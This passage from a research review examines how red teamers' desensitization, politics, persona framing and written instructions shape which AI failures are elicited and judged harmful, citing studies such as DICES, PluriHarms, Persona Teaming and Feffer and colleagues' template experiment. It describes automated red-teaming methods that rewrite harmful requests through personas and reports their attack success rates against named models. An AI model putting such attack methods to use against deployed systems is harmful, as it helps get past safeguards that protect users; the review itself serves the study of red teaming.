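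Similarly, Grégoire, Coll and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated exposure to others' pain reduces vicarious pain intensity estimation*, found that people who repeatedly see others in pain estimate that pain as less intense. Estimating pain resembles scoring the severity of a model's output, though judging a face in pain is very different from judging a paragraph of text. Rash, Prkachin and Campbell (2015), in *Observer trait anxiety is associated with response bias*, found that observers' general level of anxiety, a lasting disposition, was associated with their response bias, or how readily they reported that patients were in pain. Two red teamers could therefore have different thresholds for reporting a failure before either is exposed to harmful outputs.

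### Missing mild harms while staying with severe ones

Raising a rater's cut-off reduces the share of mild harms they catch more than the share of severe ones. The rater in the table starts with a cut-off one standard deviation above the average harmless output. Suppose mild harms seem, on average, one standard deviation worse than harmless outputs, and severe harms three. The rater would catch 50% of the mild harms and 98% of the severe ones. Raising the cut-off by half a standard deviation would lower those figures to 31% and 93%.

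For severe harms, a hardened tester's greater willingness to try the topic can outweigh this loss. Suppose a squeamish tester tries gruesome topics in one session out of ten, a hardened tester tries them in five out of ten, and both elicit failures at the same rate. The hardened tester will recognise nearly five times as many severe failures, but about 38% fewer mild ones if both try milder topics equally often. A total count would hide the loss of mild failures because it combines them with the severe ones. A team with both kinds of tester should have better coverage than a team with only one kind.

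Both effects seem to show in the interviewee who worried about clouded judgment. This person viewed images unfiltered to understand the context, while a colleague in the study needed to see them in black and white. Such filters protect people but can also remove information. Greyscale might make blood look like mud, for example, which would lower a rater's sensitivity. A moderator who can work without the filter sees more detail but may also be less disturbed by it.

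The evidence for the benefit is weak because it comes from one interviewee. The experiments on repetition give some reason to expect hardened testers to be more lenient, but none of these studies compared the topics that hardened and sensitive testers choose. To make that comparison, organisers would have to let testers choose their own topics, as Anthropic did in 2022. They would also have to admit people who find the material upsetting, whom welfare screening like that in the Korean study may exclude.

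### When testers help produce the harm

Moderators review what other people have made, while red teamers have to imagine something terrible and then try to get a model to produce it. Gillespie and colleagues describe a tester who plays a harasser, trafficker or terrorist, invents a plan for that person and then judges the model's output. They quote a red teamer who suggested as a motto that a more sinister imagination makes for better work.

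This could cause moral injury, a form of distress that comes from acting, or failing to act, against one's own moral code. Gillespie and colleagues also warn of a "loss of self", which sometimes affects undercover police officers who break rules for a good cause. Their essay draws on related research rather than a study of their own. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call red teaming "interactional labor" because testers help create the material, and they argue that taking part does more damage than watching.

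Some evidence that a person's own role matters comes from much more extreme situations. American veterans who had killed people in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had experienced. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of these symptoms. Red teamers know they are typing to a machine and that nobody is being hurt, so these comparisons show at most that role can matter.

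A closer parallel is a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They knew she wasn't real, yet their bodies showed signs of stress. The stress was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text, as most chatbots do. Pendse and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that simulated harm can upset the person causing it, though it is far from showing lasting injury.

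Most of the direct evidence from red teamers comes from interviews by Zhang and colleagues. One tester read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there, then shared what they learned with the team. The researchers also found that the better people were at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce something harmful. Pendse and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's 2022 study, in which they say red teamers felt positive about the work. But the people who answered Anthropic's wellbeing survey were reviewing transcripts, so their answers are weak evidence of how it feels to write the attacks.

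If testers feel guilty when they succeed, they have a reason to stop early or to choose requests they expect the model to refuse. Moral injury could then narrow the range of failures they try for and elicit, even if they judged outputs perfectly. Desensitization could widen that range, but a tester who is used to reading terrible things may still be reluctant to ask for them.

Some red teamers in the study worked from prepared lists of prompts, which can relieve the guilt. One found it reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". But a tester who only runs prepared prompts can't contribute unusual ideas, so what the team tries depends on whoever wrote the list.

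Red teamers may also become desensitized more slowly than moderators, because they spend less time with the material. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the nine red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on it, in stretches of about an hour and a half, while about 61% of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours. But nine people are too few to generalize from, and hours are only a rough guide to desensitization, because a red teamer's job is to find harmful output. Someone who tries each week to find something more extreme than the week before may start to regard ordinary abuse as trivial, even after relatively few hours.

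Red teaming may also be growing more like content moderation. As AI models write more of the attacks, the people who remain on red teams will spend more of their time judging outputs. That should spare them some of the guilt of producing harmful material, but they will read more outputs and have more opportunity to become hardened.

### How to measure drift in red teamers

None of these studies measured whether red teamers' judgments drift as they see more harmful output. Gillespie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming. The case for drift therefore rests on moderators' own accounts, a small change in moderators' beliefs after seeing a headline once, and small changes in how members of the public judged repeated misdeeds.

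A developer could measure the effect of exposure on testers' judgment directly by giving them a set of outputs to judge when they start and a new set every few months, and calculating d′ and c each time. The sets would have to be new because repetition itself would make the outputs seem milder. A panel would have to agree in advance which outputs were harmful. Panels can be wrong, but a fixed standard would still reveal change in a particular tester. The developer would also need newcomers to judge the later sets, in case those were harder.

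Such a study need not be large. If a tester with the accuracy of the table's first rater judged 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs on each of two occasions, the standard error of the change in c would be about 0.15. A rise of 0.5 would stand out in a single person, but a rise of 0.1, like the one among the TaskUs moderators, would take about 18 testers to detect reliably if everyone changed by the same amount, and more if some hardened while others grew more sensitive.

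## How political and moral beliefs change what raters call harmful

Two equally new red teamers can look for different failures and disagree about what is harmful because their political and moral beliefs differ. Someone who worries about voter suppression might check whether a chatbot gives out false polling dates, while someone who worries about censorship might check whether it refuses to argue for lower immigration. If the chatbot did refuse, one tester might report the refusal as a failure and the other might think it was appropriate.

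Nearly all the evidence concerns what people recognise as a failure, not which attacks they try. None of the red-teaming exercises described so far recorded testers' politics and then let them choose what to attack, so it is only a plausible guess that liberals and conservatives look for different failures. An organiser could test this by giving equal numbers of each the same pay and the same open brief, then comparing the topics they attempted rather than the failures they reported, since the two groups might also differ in what they call a failure.

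The most detailed evidence on ideology comes from studies of people judging social media posts. None of the studies cited here asked Democrats and Republicans to rate the same AI answers for political slant.

### Prejudice, dialect and swearing

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. About 59% of the participants were liberal and 29% conservative. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a dialect common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. Participants then answered questions about seven attitudes:

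- support for free speech, even when it is hateful
- belief that hate speech harms people
- racist beliefs, including resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality
- traditionalism
- belief that there is one correct way to use English
- empathy
- altruism

The table gives the correlations between some of these traits and people's average ratings. A dash means that the researchers reported no significant link.

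| Rater's trait | Prejudiced posts rated racist | Dialect posts rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.44 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Conservatives saw less racism in the prejudiced posts than liberals did but were more offended by swearing, so one group having a lower threshold for harm can't explain both results. A panel of conservatives would therefore probably record fewer racist outputs and more crude ones than a panel of liberals.

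Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that politics accounts for. That share is about 19% for how racist people found the prejudiced posts, but only 3% for swearing and below 1% for dialect, where the correlation fell just short of statistical significance. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, provides stronger evidence on dialect. Conservatives found the dialect posts, some of which also contained swearing, both more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

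In the first study, beliefs predicted ratings better than race did. Black participants rated the prejudiced posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, averaging 3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5. That gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, compared with 0.37 for politics. A developer who uses race to decide which raters judge which harms may be using the weaker predictor.

The strongest correlations may be partly circular. The questionnaire on racist beliefs covers denial of racial inequality, and one of the prejudiced posts claims that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. Someone who agrees with a claim in a questionnaire is unlikely to call it racist in a post. Rating the posts could also have influenced participants' answers to the questionnaires, which came afterward. Sap and colleagues report no significant link between politics and ratings of prejudiced posts in their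 second study, though it had far fewer participants.

The researchers also decided which posts were prejudiced. Some people would call one post, which asks why there is no white history month, a political complaint. The study shows that raters with different politics disagree about such posts, but it has no neutral standard for deciding who is right.

### A lower threshold or a bias towards one's own side

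Someone who flags more attacks on liberals than another rater does might have a lower threshold for all political abuse, or might be protecting liberals. Telling these apart requires attacks on both sides. Let D_L be how much more often left-wing raters than right-wing raters flag attacks on the left, and let D_R be the same difference for attacks on the right. Then:

general gap = (D_L + D_R) / 2

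own-side gap = (D_L − D_R) / 2

The general gap is how much more left-wing raters flag attacks, regardless of the target. The own-side gap is how much each group additionally favours its own side.

The posts in Sap and colleagues' study did not attack liberals or conservatives, so their data can't provide these figures. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues have suitable data in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), but it comes from AI models playing people. They had each model answer a political questionnaire as 200,000 personas, then picked 200 from the far economic left and 200 from the far right. These personas judged 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and that human annotators had already labelled as hateful.

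| Model | Attacks on liberals flagged (left / right personas) | Attacks on conservatives flagged (left / right personas) | General gap | Own-side gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.4% / 47.9% | 56.2% / 42.0% | 16 points | 2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 54.0% / 37.3% | 43.4% / 50.9% | 5 points | 12 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6% / 51.0% | 53.9% / 61.6% | 5 points | 13 points |

In the smallest model, the left-wing personas flagged more of everything. In the two larger models, each side was stricter about attacks on itself.

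The general gap looks like a difference in threshold, but this test can't confirm that because it included no harmless posts for the personas to flag wrongly. Another test by Civelli and colleagues did include harmless posts. In all three models, left-wing libertarian personas caught more of the hate speech than right-wing authoritarian ones, but more of their flags were mistaken. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, and a lower threshold among the left-wing libertarian personas would produce this pattern.

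Raters with a higher threshold for calling anything harmful will undercount abuse of both sides, while own-side bias can change which side appears to receive more abuse. A panel of the largest model's left-wing personas would find more hateful attacks on liberals than on conservatives (70% vs. 54%), while a panel of its right-wing personas would find the opposite (51% vs. 62%). A developer who used only one of these panels would see no sign of the bias.

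These figures are probably poor evidence of how large either gap is in people. The researchers chose the most extreme personas they could, and a model told to act as a partisan may produce a caricature. There is little evidence from humans. Chang (2024), in *Uncovering Biases with Reflective Large Language Models*, cites data from 2016 in which Democratic and Republican annotators judged news about political scandals. According to Chang, the data suggest that partisans may be harsher about scandals in their own party. It is unclear whether the comparison is with the other party's annotators or with the same annotators' judgments of the other party's scandals. Either result would be a reason not to assume that people always defend their own side.

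### How much a rater's background explains

Datasets in which many people judge the same chatbot conversations can show how much of the disagreement is related to raters' backgrounds. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the best known of these. Its conversations resemble red-teaming transcripts because the people chatting were trying to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans answered 16 safety questions about each of 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings of every conversation. Another part covers 990 conversations, with raters from India and the United States.

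Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues analysed both parts in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023). In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 safe. Black raters were more likely to call it unsafe (70%) than white raters (36%). Across all the conversations, however, race alone made no clear difference to the ratings. Its effect depended on gender and other traits. For example, East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white men to call one unsafe.

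To measure how much such traits explain, Homan and colleagues first fitted a statistical model using only which rater gave each rating and which conversation it was for. It accounted for about 58.8% of the variance in the ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%.

Demographics may explain more than 1.6% of the variance, because the first model already gave each rater a personal level of strictness, including any part of it that came from age or race. On their own, the added variables accounted for 28 to 30%, but that figure is too high for demographics because it includes the phase of data collection, which was associated with the largest differences. The analysis therefore sets only an upper limit on the demographic share. About 40% of the variance remained unexplained even with everything included, and must come from individual reactions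 to particular conversations and from chance.

DICES does not list politics among the traits it records. The newer *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) covers raters' politics, moral beliefs, values and empathy. For this dataset, 100 Americans each rated 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible), imagining that the assistant would give a helpful and accurate answer. The researchers chose mostly borderline requests.

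| What the analysis used to predict ratings | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Raters' traits | 2.3% |
| Raters' traits and combinations of them | 6.9% |
| Features of the request | 27.3% |

The request being judged affected ratings far more than the rater's traits did. Traits explained 2.3% of all the variation in ratings, but much of the total comes from some requests being plainly worse than others. Traits must therefore explain a larger share of the disagreement between raters. For instance, if differences in raters' general strictness accounted for 10% of the total variance, traits would explain nearly a quarter of those differences.

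More liberal raters gave lower harm ratings, as did men and people with more education. In Sap and colleagues' study, liberals were also more lenient about swearing but stricter about prejudice, and Civelli and colleagues' left-wing personas were mostly stricter about hate speech. Whether liberals or conservatives are stricter seems to depend on the material. Moral values had a similar effect in *PluriHarms*, where people who leaned towards authority and power, and away from concern for everyone's welfare, gave slightly more weight to sexual content and less to harm to children and to unfairness.

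People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, whereas desensitization would have lowered them. However, Homan and colleagues cite a study of 17,280 raters in which people who often saw others attacked online were less likely to call posts toxic. Being attacked may affect ratings differently from seeing others attacked.

A list of traits misses much of what distinguishes one rater from another. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it had learned from the group's average ratings. So people have consistent tendencies that the average hides. However, some of the improvement may come from learning how someone uses the scale, and an error of nearly 20 points is still large. A developer could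 learn more about a rater from a trial batch of ratings than from a form asking about age, race and party.

### Real differences or unstable answers

Researchers disagree about how to handle differences between raters. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately treat these differences as diversity and reject the assumption that developers should remove them. A reply that most people find harmless may still hurt a minority, and a single majority label hides this. The links between ratings and attitudes support their view. In Sap and colleagues' study, people who believed that hate speech does harm saw more racism in the posts, which would not have happened if people were answering at random.

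Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of research into surveys to argue that many ratings don't reflect any real preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. People may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They may also make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. If AI developers treat such answers as values, they train and test models on noise.

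Ghafouri and colleagues found people in two datasets who gave very different ratings to the same or equivalent content. One person rated the same exchange, a user and a chatbot saying hello to each other, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In *PluriHarms*, one rater gave 100 to a request for help in making a nuclear reactor dangerous and 0 to another wording of it. Across 281 comparisons of requests that meant the same thing, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. Ghafouri and colleagues' higher headline figure of 36% includes some pairs in which they expected one request to seem worse. The figures also come from only seven pairs of requests, three of them equivalent in meaning.

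The more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency would not simply cancel out in a large group, as random errors would. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Raters' politics, demographics and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so there is no sign that either liberals or conservatives have less stable opinions.

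The 18.6% is hard to interpret. Inconsistent raters tended to be lenient, so removing them also removes lenient opinions, some of which may be sincere. The scale itself may create part of the link between leniency and inconsistency, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether filtering raters this way produces better models.

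*PluriHarms* contains evidence for both sides of the dispute. People's past ratings help predict their later ones, so the ratings reflect some lasting opinion, but a change of wording can change them a lot. Aroyo and colleagues concede that researchers need better ways to separate sincere beliefs from mistakes and badly designed questions.

Asking people to rate the same outputs twice would help. Suppose each rating combines a lasting view with some random variation. Two people's ratings of an output then differ for both reasons, while one person's two ratings differ only because of the random part. This gives:

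lasting share of disagreement = 1 − (average squared difference within a person) / (average squared difference between people)

If one person's repeat ratings of the same item typically differ by 15 points and two people's ratings differ by 30, the lasting share is 1 − 225/900, or 75%. When the share is high, the raters really disagree about harm, and the red team should record both views. The team needs clearer questions or more careful raters if the share is low.

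Even a lasting difference between raters may not come from their values, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, people can interpret a word differently and apply their own interpretation consistently. If one rater takes "harmful" to mean dangerous and another takes it to mean offensive, they will keep disagreeing until someone defines the word.

### When the choice of judge changes the result

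The choice of raters can change how many failures a red team records. In DICES, safety experts at Google and the majority of crowd raters disagreed about 34% of the 350 conversations. Only the experts judged the conversation unsafe in 30% of the 350, and only the crowd majority did in 4%. A developer that relied on the crowd majority would therefore have counted far fewer failures than one that relied on the experts.

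Most red-teaming studies now use automated judges. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, and only 13 used human raters. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the automated judge.

Wan and colleagues then had eight automated judges assess identical outputs from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One judge looked for phrases typical of a refusal. Three were classifiers, programs trained to label text, and four were the language model GPT-4o with different instructions. For one of the two attacks in the study, the first author also judged all 1,040 responses. These are the success rates according to that human rater and the two judges that disagreed most about which model was weaker:

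| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 looked like the more robust of the two models under the HarmBench classifier but the less robust under OpenAI Moderation. The models were within a percentage point of each other under the other six judges. Only the gap under OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

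The reversal comes partly from different ideas of harm and partly from error. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that the human rater counted as successes, and 14 of the 16 involved misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human rater did not, but 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

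The judges agreed about most responses because most were clearly safe. All eight called 918 of the 1,040 responses safe and 10 harmful. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successful attacks that the human rater found. When an attack rarely works, its measured success rate therefore depends largely on disputed cases. Every judge gave the study's other attack a much higher success rate, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A developer can trust a gap that large whichever judge it uses, but not a gap of two or three points.

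This experiment did not measure anyone's politics, but a developer who uses an automated judge can adopt its answers to politically contested questions without noticing. For example, OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, so a developer who relies on it will tend to overlook a harm that people dispute. The human rater counted weapon-making instructions as harmful even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. These rules involved a moral choice, and someone with other beliefs might have drawn either line elsewhere. Wan and colleagues don't treat the resulting labels as the truth.

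Automated judges may also reflect the leanings of some groups more than others. Sap and colleagues compared human ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxic-language detector. On prejudiced posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant. It may also have arisen because the second group rated nearly all these posts as very racist, so their ratings would have varied too little to correlate strongly with the detector's scores.

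Wan and colleagues suggest that researchers comparing models or attacks consider reporting results from more than one judge. A developer with human raters could similarly calculate separate success rates for liberal and conservative raters, provided both groups judge the same outputs.

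## AI testers given different personas and instructions

With an AI attacker, researchers can do the equivalent of temporarily changing a person's politics or making them forget one set of instructions before reading another, which they can't do with human testers. One research team changed the persona that the attacker adopted, and another changed its instructions.

### Rewriting a request as someone else

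In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added personas to RainbowPlus, an existing program for automated red teaming. The program starts from a seed prompt, a harmful request taken from a public benchmark. In each round it picks a kind of risk, such as discrimination, and a style of attack, and has a language model rewrite the seed to fit both. It sends the rewritten requests to the target model, and a judge model labels each reply safe or unsafe.

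In the persona version, the rewriting model also receives a description of a person and rewrites the request to suit how that person would think and communicate. Deng and colleagues wrote four descriptions themselves, two of experts (a political strategist and a historian who disputes Western accounts of the Cold War) and two of ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother in Texas and a yoga instructor in Pittsburgh). The expert descriptions focus on careers and skills, while the ordinary-user descriptions focus on age, ethnicity, religion, politics, wealth and daily habits.

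A model can also generate the personas. It writes one to suit the seed prompt, then scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 on how well each fits the request. The program keeps the new persona if it scores at least as high as the current one.

In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the attack prompts, answered them and judged the answers. Each kind of tester had 200 rounds of ten rewrites. The 2026 follow-up, *PersonaTeaming*, reports results for six target models, including GPT-4o. In this table, higher diversity means the attacks share fewer words.

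| Tester | Success, GPT-4o | Success, six models | Rounds with a success, six models | Diversity, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 11% | 15% | 58% | 0.60 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 21% | 68% | 0.50 |
| Historian | 28% | 26% | 78% | 0.54 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14% | 55% | 0.53 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13% | 55% | 0.61 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 22% | 62% | 0.63 |
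| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 16% | 61% | 0.67 |

The diversity column shows averages of the paper's results for the individual models. The paper's summary table gives higher figures for all four handwritten personas, but those figures don't match the individual results.

### More successes, but in few new places

The expert personas clearly raised the success rate. The handwritten personas of ordinary users did slightly better than no persona against GPT-4o, but slightly worse on average across the six models. Deng and colleagues suggest that the historian persona did so well because it led to a kind of attack already among RainbowPlus's styles, although they also saw more variation in how that attack was used. Some of the gain may therefore come from using one effective kind of attack more often.

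The success rate also doesn't show how the successes were spread across rounds. Against GPT-4o, the program without a persona had about 220 successes in 88 of its 200 rounds, or 2.5 per successful round. The generated experts had about 460 successes in 94 rounds, or 4.9 per successful round. Their success rate was about twice as high, but they succeeded in only six more rounds. Each round combines one kind of risk with one style of attack, so the number of successful rounds is a better indicator of coverage than the success rate, though still a rough one because several rounds can expose the same weakness.

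The historian persona had the widest reach by that measure, succeeding in 156 rounds, yet its attacks shared more words with one another than attacks written without a persona. Varied wording is a poor proxy for coverage because two requests with no words in common can exploit the same flaw.

The table seems to suggest that experts find more failures and ordinary people find more varied ones. *PersonaTeaming* tentatively attributes the higher success to stated motives and goals, and the greater diversity to details such as age, job and family situation. But the personas also differed in other ways. The strategist's description lists skill at psychological manipulation, while the mother's lists an interest in meal planning. The prompt for inventing experts asked for people who would be good at producing "harmful variations" of a request, while the prompt for inventing ordinary users asked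 for people who would be good at producing "interesting variations". The results matched these instructions, with the generated experts producing more harm and the generated users more variety.

To isolate the effect of a disposition, researchers would need pairs of personas that differ in only one trait. For example, they could run the same strategist persona with and without an ideological motive, keeping the job, skills and age fixed.

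*AutoRed* (2025), which describes another persona-based method, comes a little closer to temperament because it classifies the personas that succeeded most often by attitude. Of these, 49% were neutral, 47% positive and only 2% negative. These figures alone don't show whether hostility helps an attacker, because the comparison needs the same breakdown for the personas that failed. If only 2% of all the personas were negative, a negative attitude made no difference.

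### What a persona leaves out

Deng and colleagues warn that personas are "far from capturing actual, diverse human expertise and lived experience" and are sometimes fairly stereotypical. They did not design the method to reproduce what people with these backgrounds would do. A model playing a graduate of a regional Korean university could probably produce the insult for such graduates, but it is less likely to be able to produce what the private tutor in the Korean study had learned from older students about parents in one school district.

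The human testers in *PersonaTeaming* were 11 professionals who evaluate and red team AI systems. One observed that most of the attacks generated from their personas sounded like outsiders describing a group. The paper recommends describing a persona's circumstances instead of what a group is supposedly like, and asking people with relevant experience to review the personas used for high-stakes subjects. It also recommends that researchers report which personas failed to elicit harm, so that readers don't take the results as a ranking of which identities make the best attackers.

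Ten of these 11 people wrote at least one persona about themselves, usually mentioning hobbies and background, while their third-person personas tended to have special skills. They were less willing to push towards harmful content when they wrote as "I". One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." Red teamers who feel guilty about what they elicit might therefore test more topics if they could attribute the requests to an invented character. However, requests from an invented character, such as a spy, may look less like those of real users.

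Participants who edited the generated attacks more had more successes (r = 0.79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68). Persistence may have helped, but the session also lasted only about half an hour, so writing new personas left less time for editing, and people whose first persona failed had more reason to write another. The study had 11 participants, too few to separate these explanations.

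### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

Feffer and colleagues studied instructions instead of personas. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them with human testers and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions:

- subject, from any bad behaviour to one named risk
- length, from a single line to more than 500 words
- examples, from none to complete worked attacks
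- definitions of harm, from none to detailed categories
- expertise, from no requirement to a professional licence
- the target and how testers reach it, from a chat window to direct access to a working agent
- rules of conduct, from a list of forbidden actions to an order to ignore ethics
- the tester's role, which may include judging and reporting as well as attacking
- evaluation, from a yes-or-no label afterwards to a score that guides the next attempt
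- the format of findings, from free text to a fixed template
- limits on time or attempts, with time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks
- timing, with testers working together or separately
- incentives, such as pay, prizes or an appeal to AI safety

Two exercises that look for the same harm in the same system can therefore have almost entirely different instructions. Human testers often receive a list of things they must not do, while AI attackers are often told that no ethical or legal limits apply.

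### Forty-five versions of the instructions

For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues chose five real sets of instructions, or templates, written for human testers. They came from Anthropic's 2022 crowdwork, a chatbot study at Meta, the Korean study of regional universities, a security exercise involving Gray Swan, and a competition involving the British government's AI Security Institute. The templates ranged from 73 to 373 words.

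A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each template to ask for harm to people's autonomy, bodies or minds, at three levels of detail. The lowest level named only the broad harm, such as physical harm. The middle level named a narrower type, such as loss of life. The highest added a specific example, such as instructions for making a particular poison. Combining the five templates with three harms and three levels gave 45 sets of instructions.

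The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them by a fixed procedure. The team sent all the attacks to five target models that anyone can download. Of the 22,500 attacks sent, 20,812 gave usable results. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rates | Highest odds ÷ lowest odds |
|---|---|---|
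| Level of detail | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% | 1.17 |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | 1.36 |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | 1.65 |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | 1.29 |

All four features were statistically significant in the main analysis. Together they explain only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack works, so they are weak predictors of whether any single attack will succeed. A difference of seven percentage points is still large when the overall success rate is about 17%.

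The average success rates at each level of detail hide opposite trends for different types of harm. As instructions became more specific, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, success for physical harm fell from 13.9% to about 5%. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe harm triggers refusals in a model that guards against it, while vaguer requests get through.

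However, the subject also changed as the instructions became more detailed. For autonomy, the middle level of detail specified copyright infringement, and the highest was a request for a long passage from a particular novel. Because each kind of harm had only one such sequence of instructions, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of more specific instructions from the effect of switching to copyright.

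### Five templates behind 20,812 results

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Feffer and colleagues assigned the harm and the level of detail, but examples and definitions came with the templates, and length depended partly on the template too. Only the Anthropic and AI Security Institute templates included examples, and only the Meta and AI Security Institute templates defined harm. Each comparison is between two templates and three others, so any difference in results could come from something else that distinguishes the templates, such as tone or rules of conduct.

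In the replication, the researchers had an undisclosed frontier model rewrite the instructions and write the attacks. Success rates rose overall, and detail and length remained significant. Examples (p = 0.083) and definitions (p = 0.18) were not significant when the analysis allowed for other differences between templates, but became highly significant when the researchers dropped that allowance. They dropped it because, with only five templates, it overlaps heavily with those two features. That is true, but without it the analysis treats thousands of attacks derived from the same text as independent evidence. It is safer to conclude that the choice of template matters than that examples help and definitions hurt.

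The team also used the frontier model as a sixth target. All four effects kept the same direction when the researchers analysed the six models together. For the frontier model alone, three of the four features had significant effects, but the effect of length was not significant (p = 0.33).

Instructions matter about as much as the choice of target only when the targets are similarly easy to attack. Among the original five targets, a typical change of target shifted the odds of success by a factor of only 1.31, little more than a typical change in the kind of harm. Adding the much better defended frontier model raised the factor for a change of target to about 5.7.

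### Instructions as a rival explanation

The same model wrote the attacks with examples, which succeeded 21.7% of the time, and those without, which succeeded 14.4% of the time. If two human teams had written them, an organiser might have concluded that the more successful team was more skilled or enjoyed attacking more.

The same mistake is possible whenever two exercises differ in both testers and instructions. For instance, Anthropic's crowdworkers and the *STAR* testers attacked different subjects, but *STAR*'s parameterised instructions largely determined what its testers attacked.

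Instructions can make an attacker seem to have a different personality. In one of Feffer and colleagues' examples, two templates specified the same kind of harm and level of detail. The security template led to an attack about monitoring an online community, and Anthropic's led to one about counselling a distressed client. Someone who read only the attacks might guess that an engineer wrote one and a therapist the other. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common this is.

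*Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) provides related evidence from human crowdworkers by examining the instructions they received for 14 datasets. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed the same pattern of two to four words. Most instructions had only a few examples, so workers could easily notice the pattern and copy it. A researcher who found the same phrase throughout the finished dataset might blame the workers' lack of imagination, when the phrase came from the instructions.

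However, instructions alone can't explain differences between people who received the same ones. Anthropic's workers all got the same brief, and some were still much more effective than others.

Nobody knows how large the effects in Feffer and colleagues' experiment would be in people. GLM-4.7-Flash is a small model and sometimes lost track of the task. When given instructions about harm to autonomy, it wrote one first draft that only asked for an explanation of climate change. If some instructions confused the model more than others, their success rates would differ for a reason that wouldn't apply to people. On the other hand, people skim instructions, forget them and ask organisers what they mean. New instructions did change how human workers attacked in the older chatbot exercise that discouraged profanity, but that exercise did not test these four features.

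The effect of instructions probably also varies from person to person. Feffer and colleagues cite studies of design and decision-making in which expertise and cognitive style affected how people responded to the framing of a problem. An unsure beginner might stay close to the suggested topics, while a confident hobbyist might ignore them. The effect would then depend on the tester's disposition, and an average over all testers would hide these differences. Organisers could check by measuring testers' traits, randomly assigning each tester one of two versions of the instructions, and comparing the topics each person tries.

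### Whose preferences an automated attacker follows

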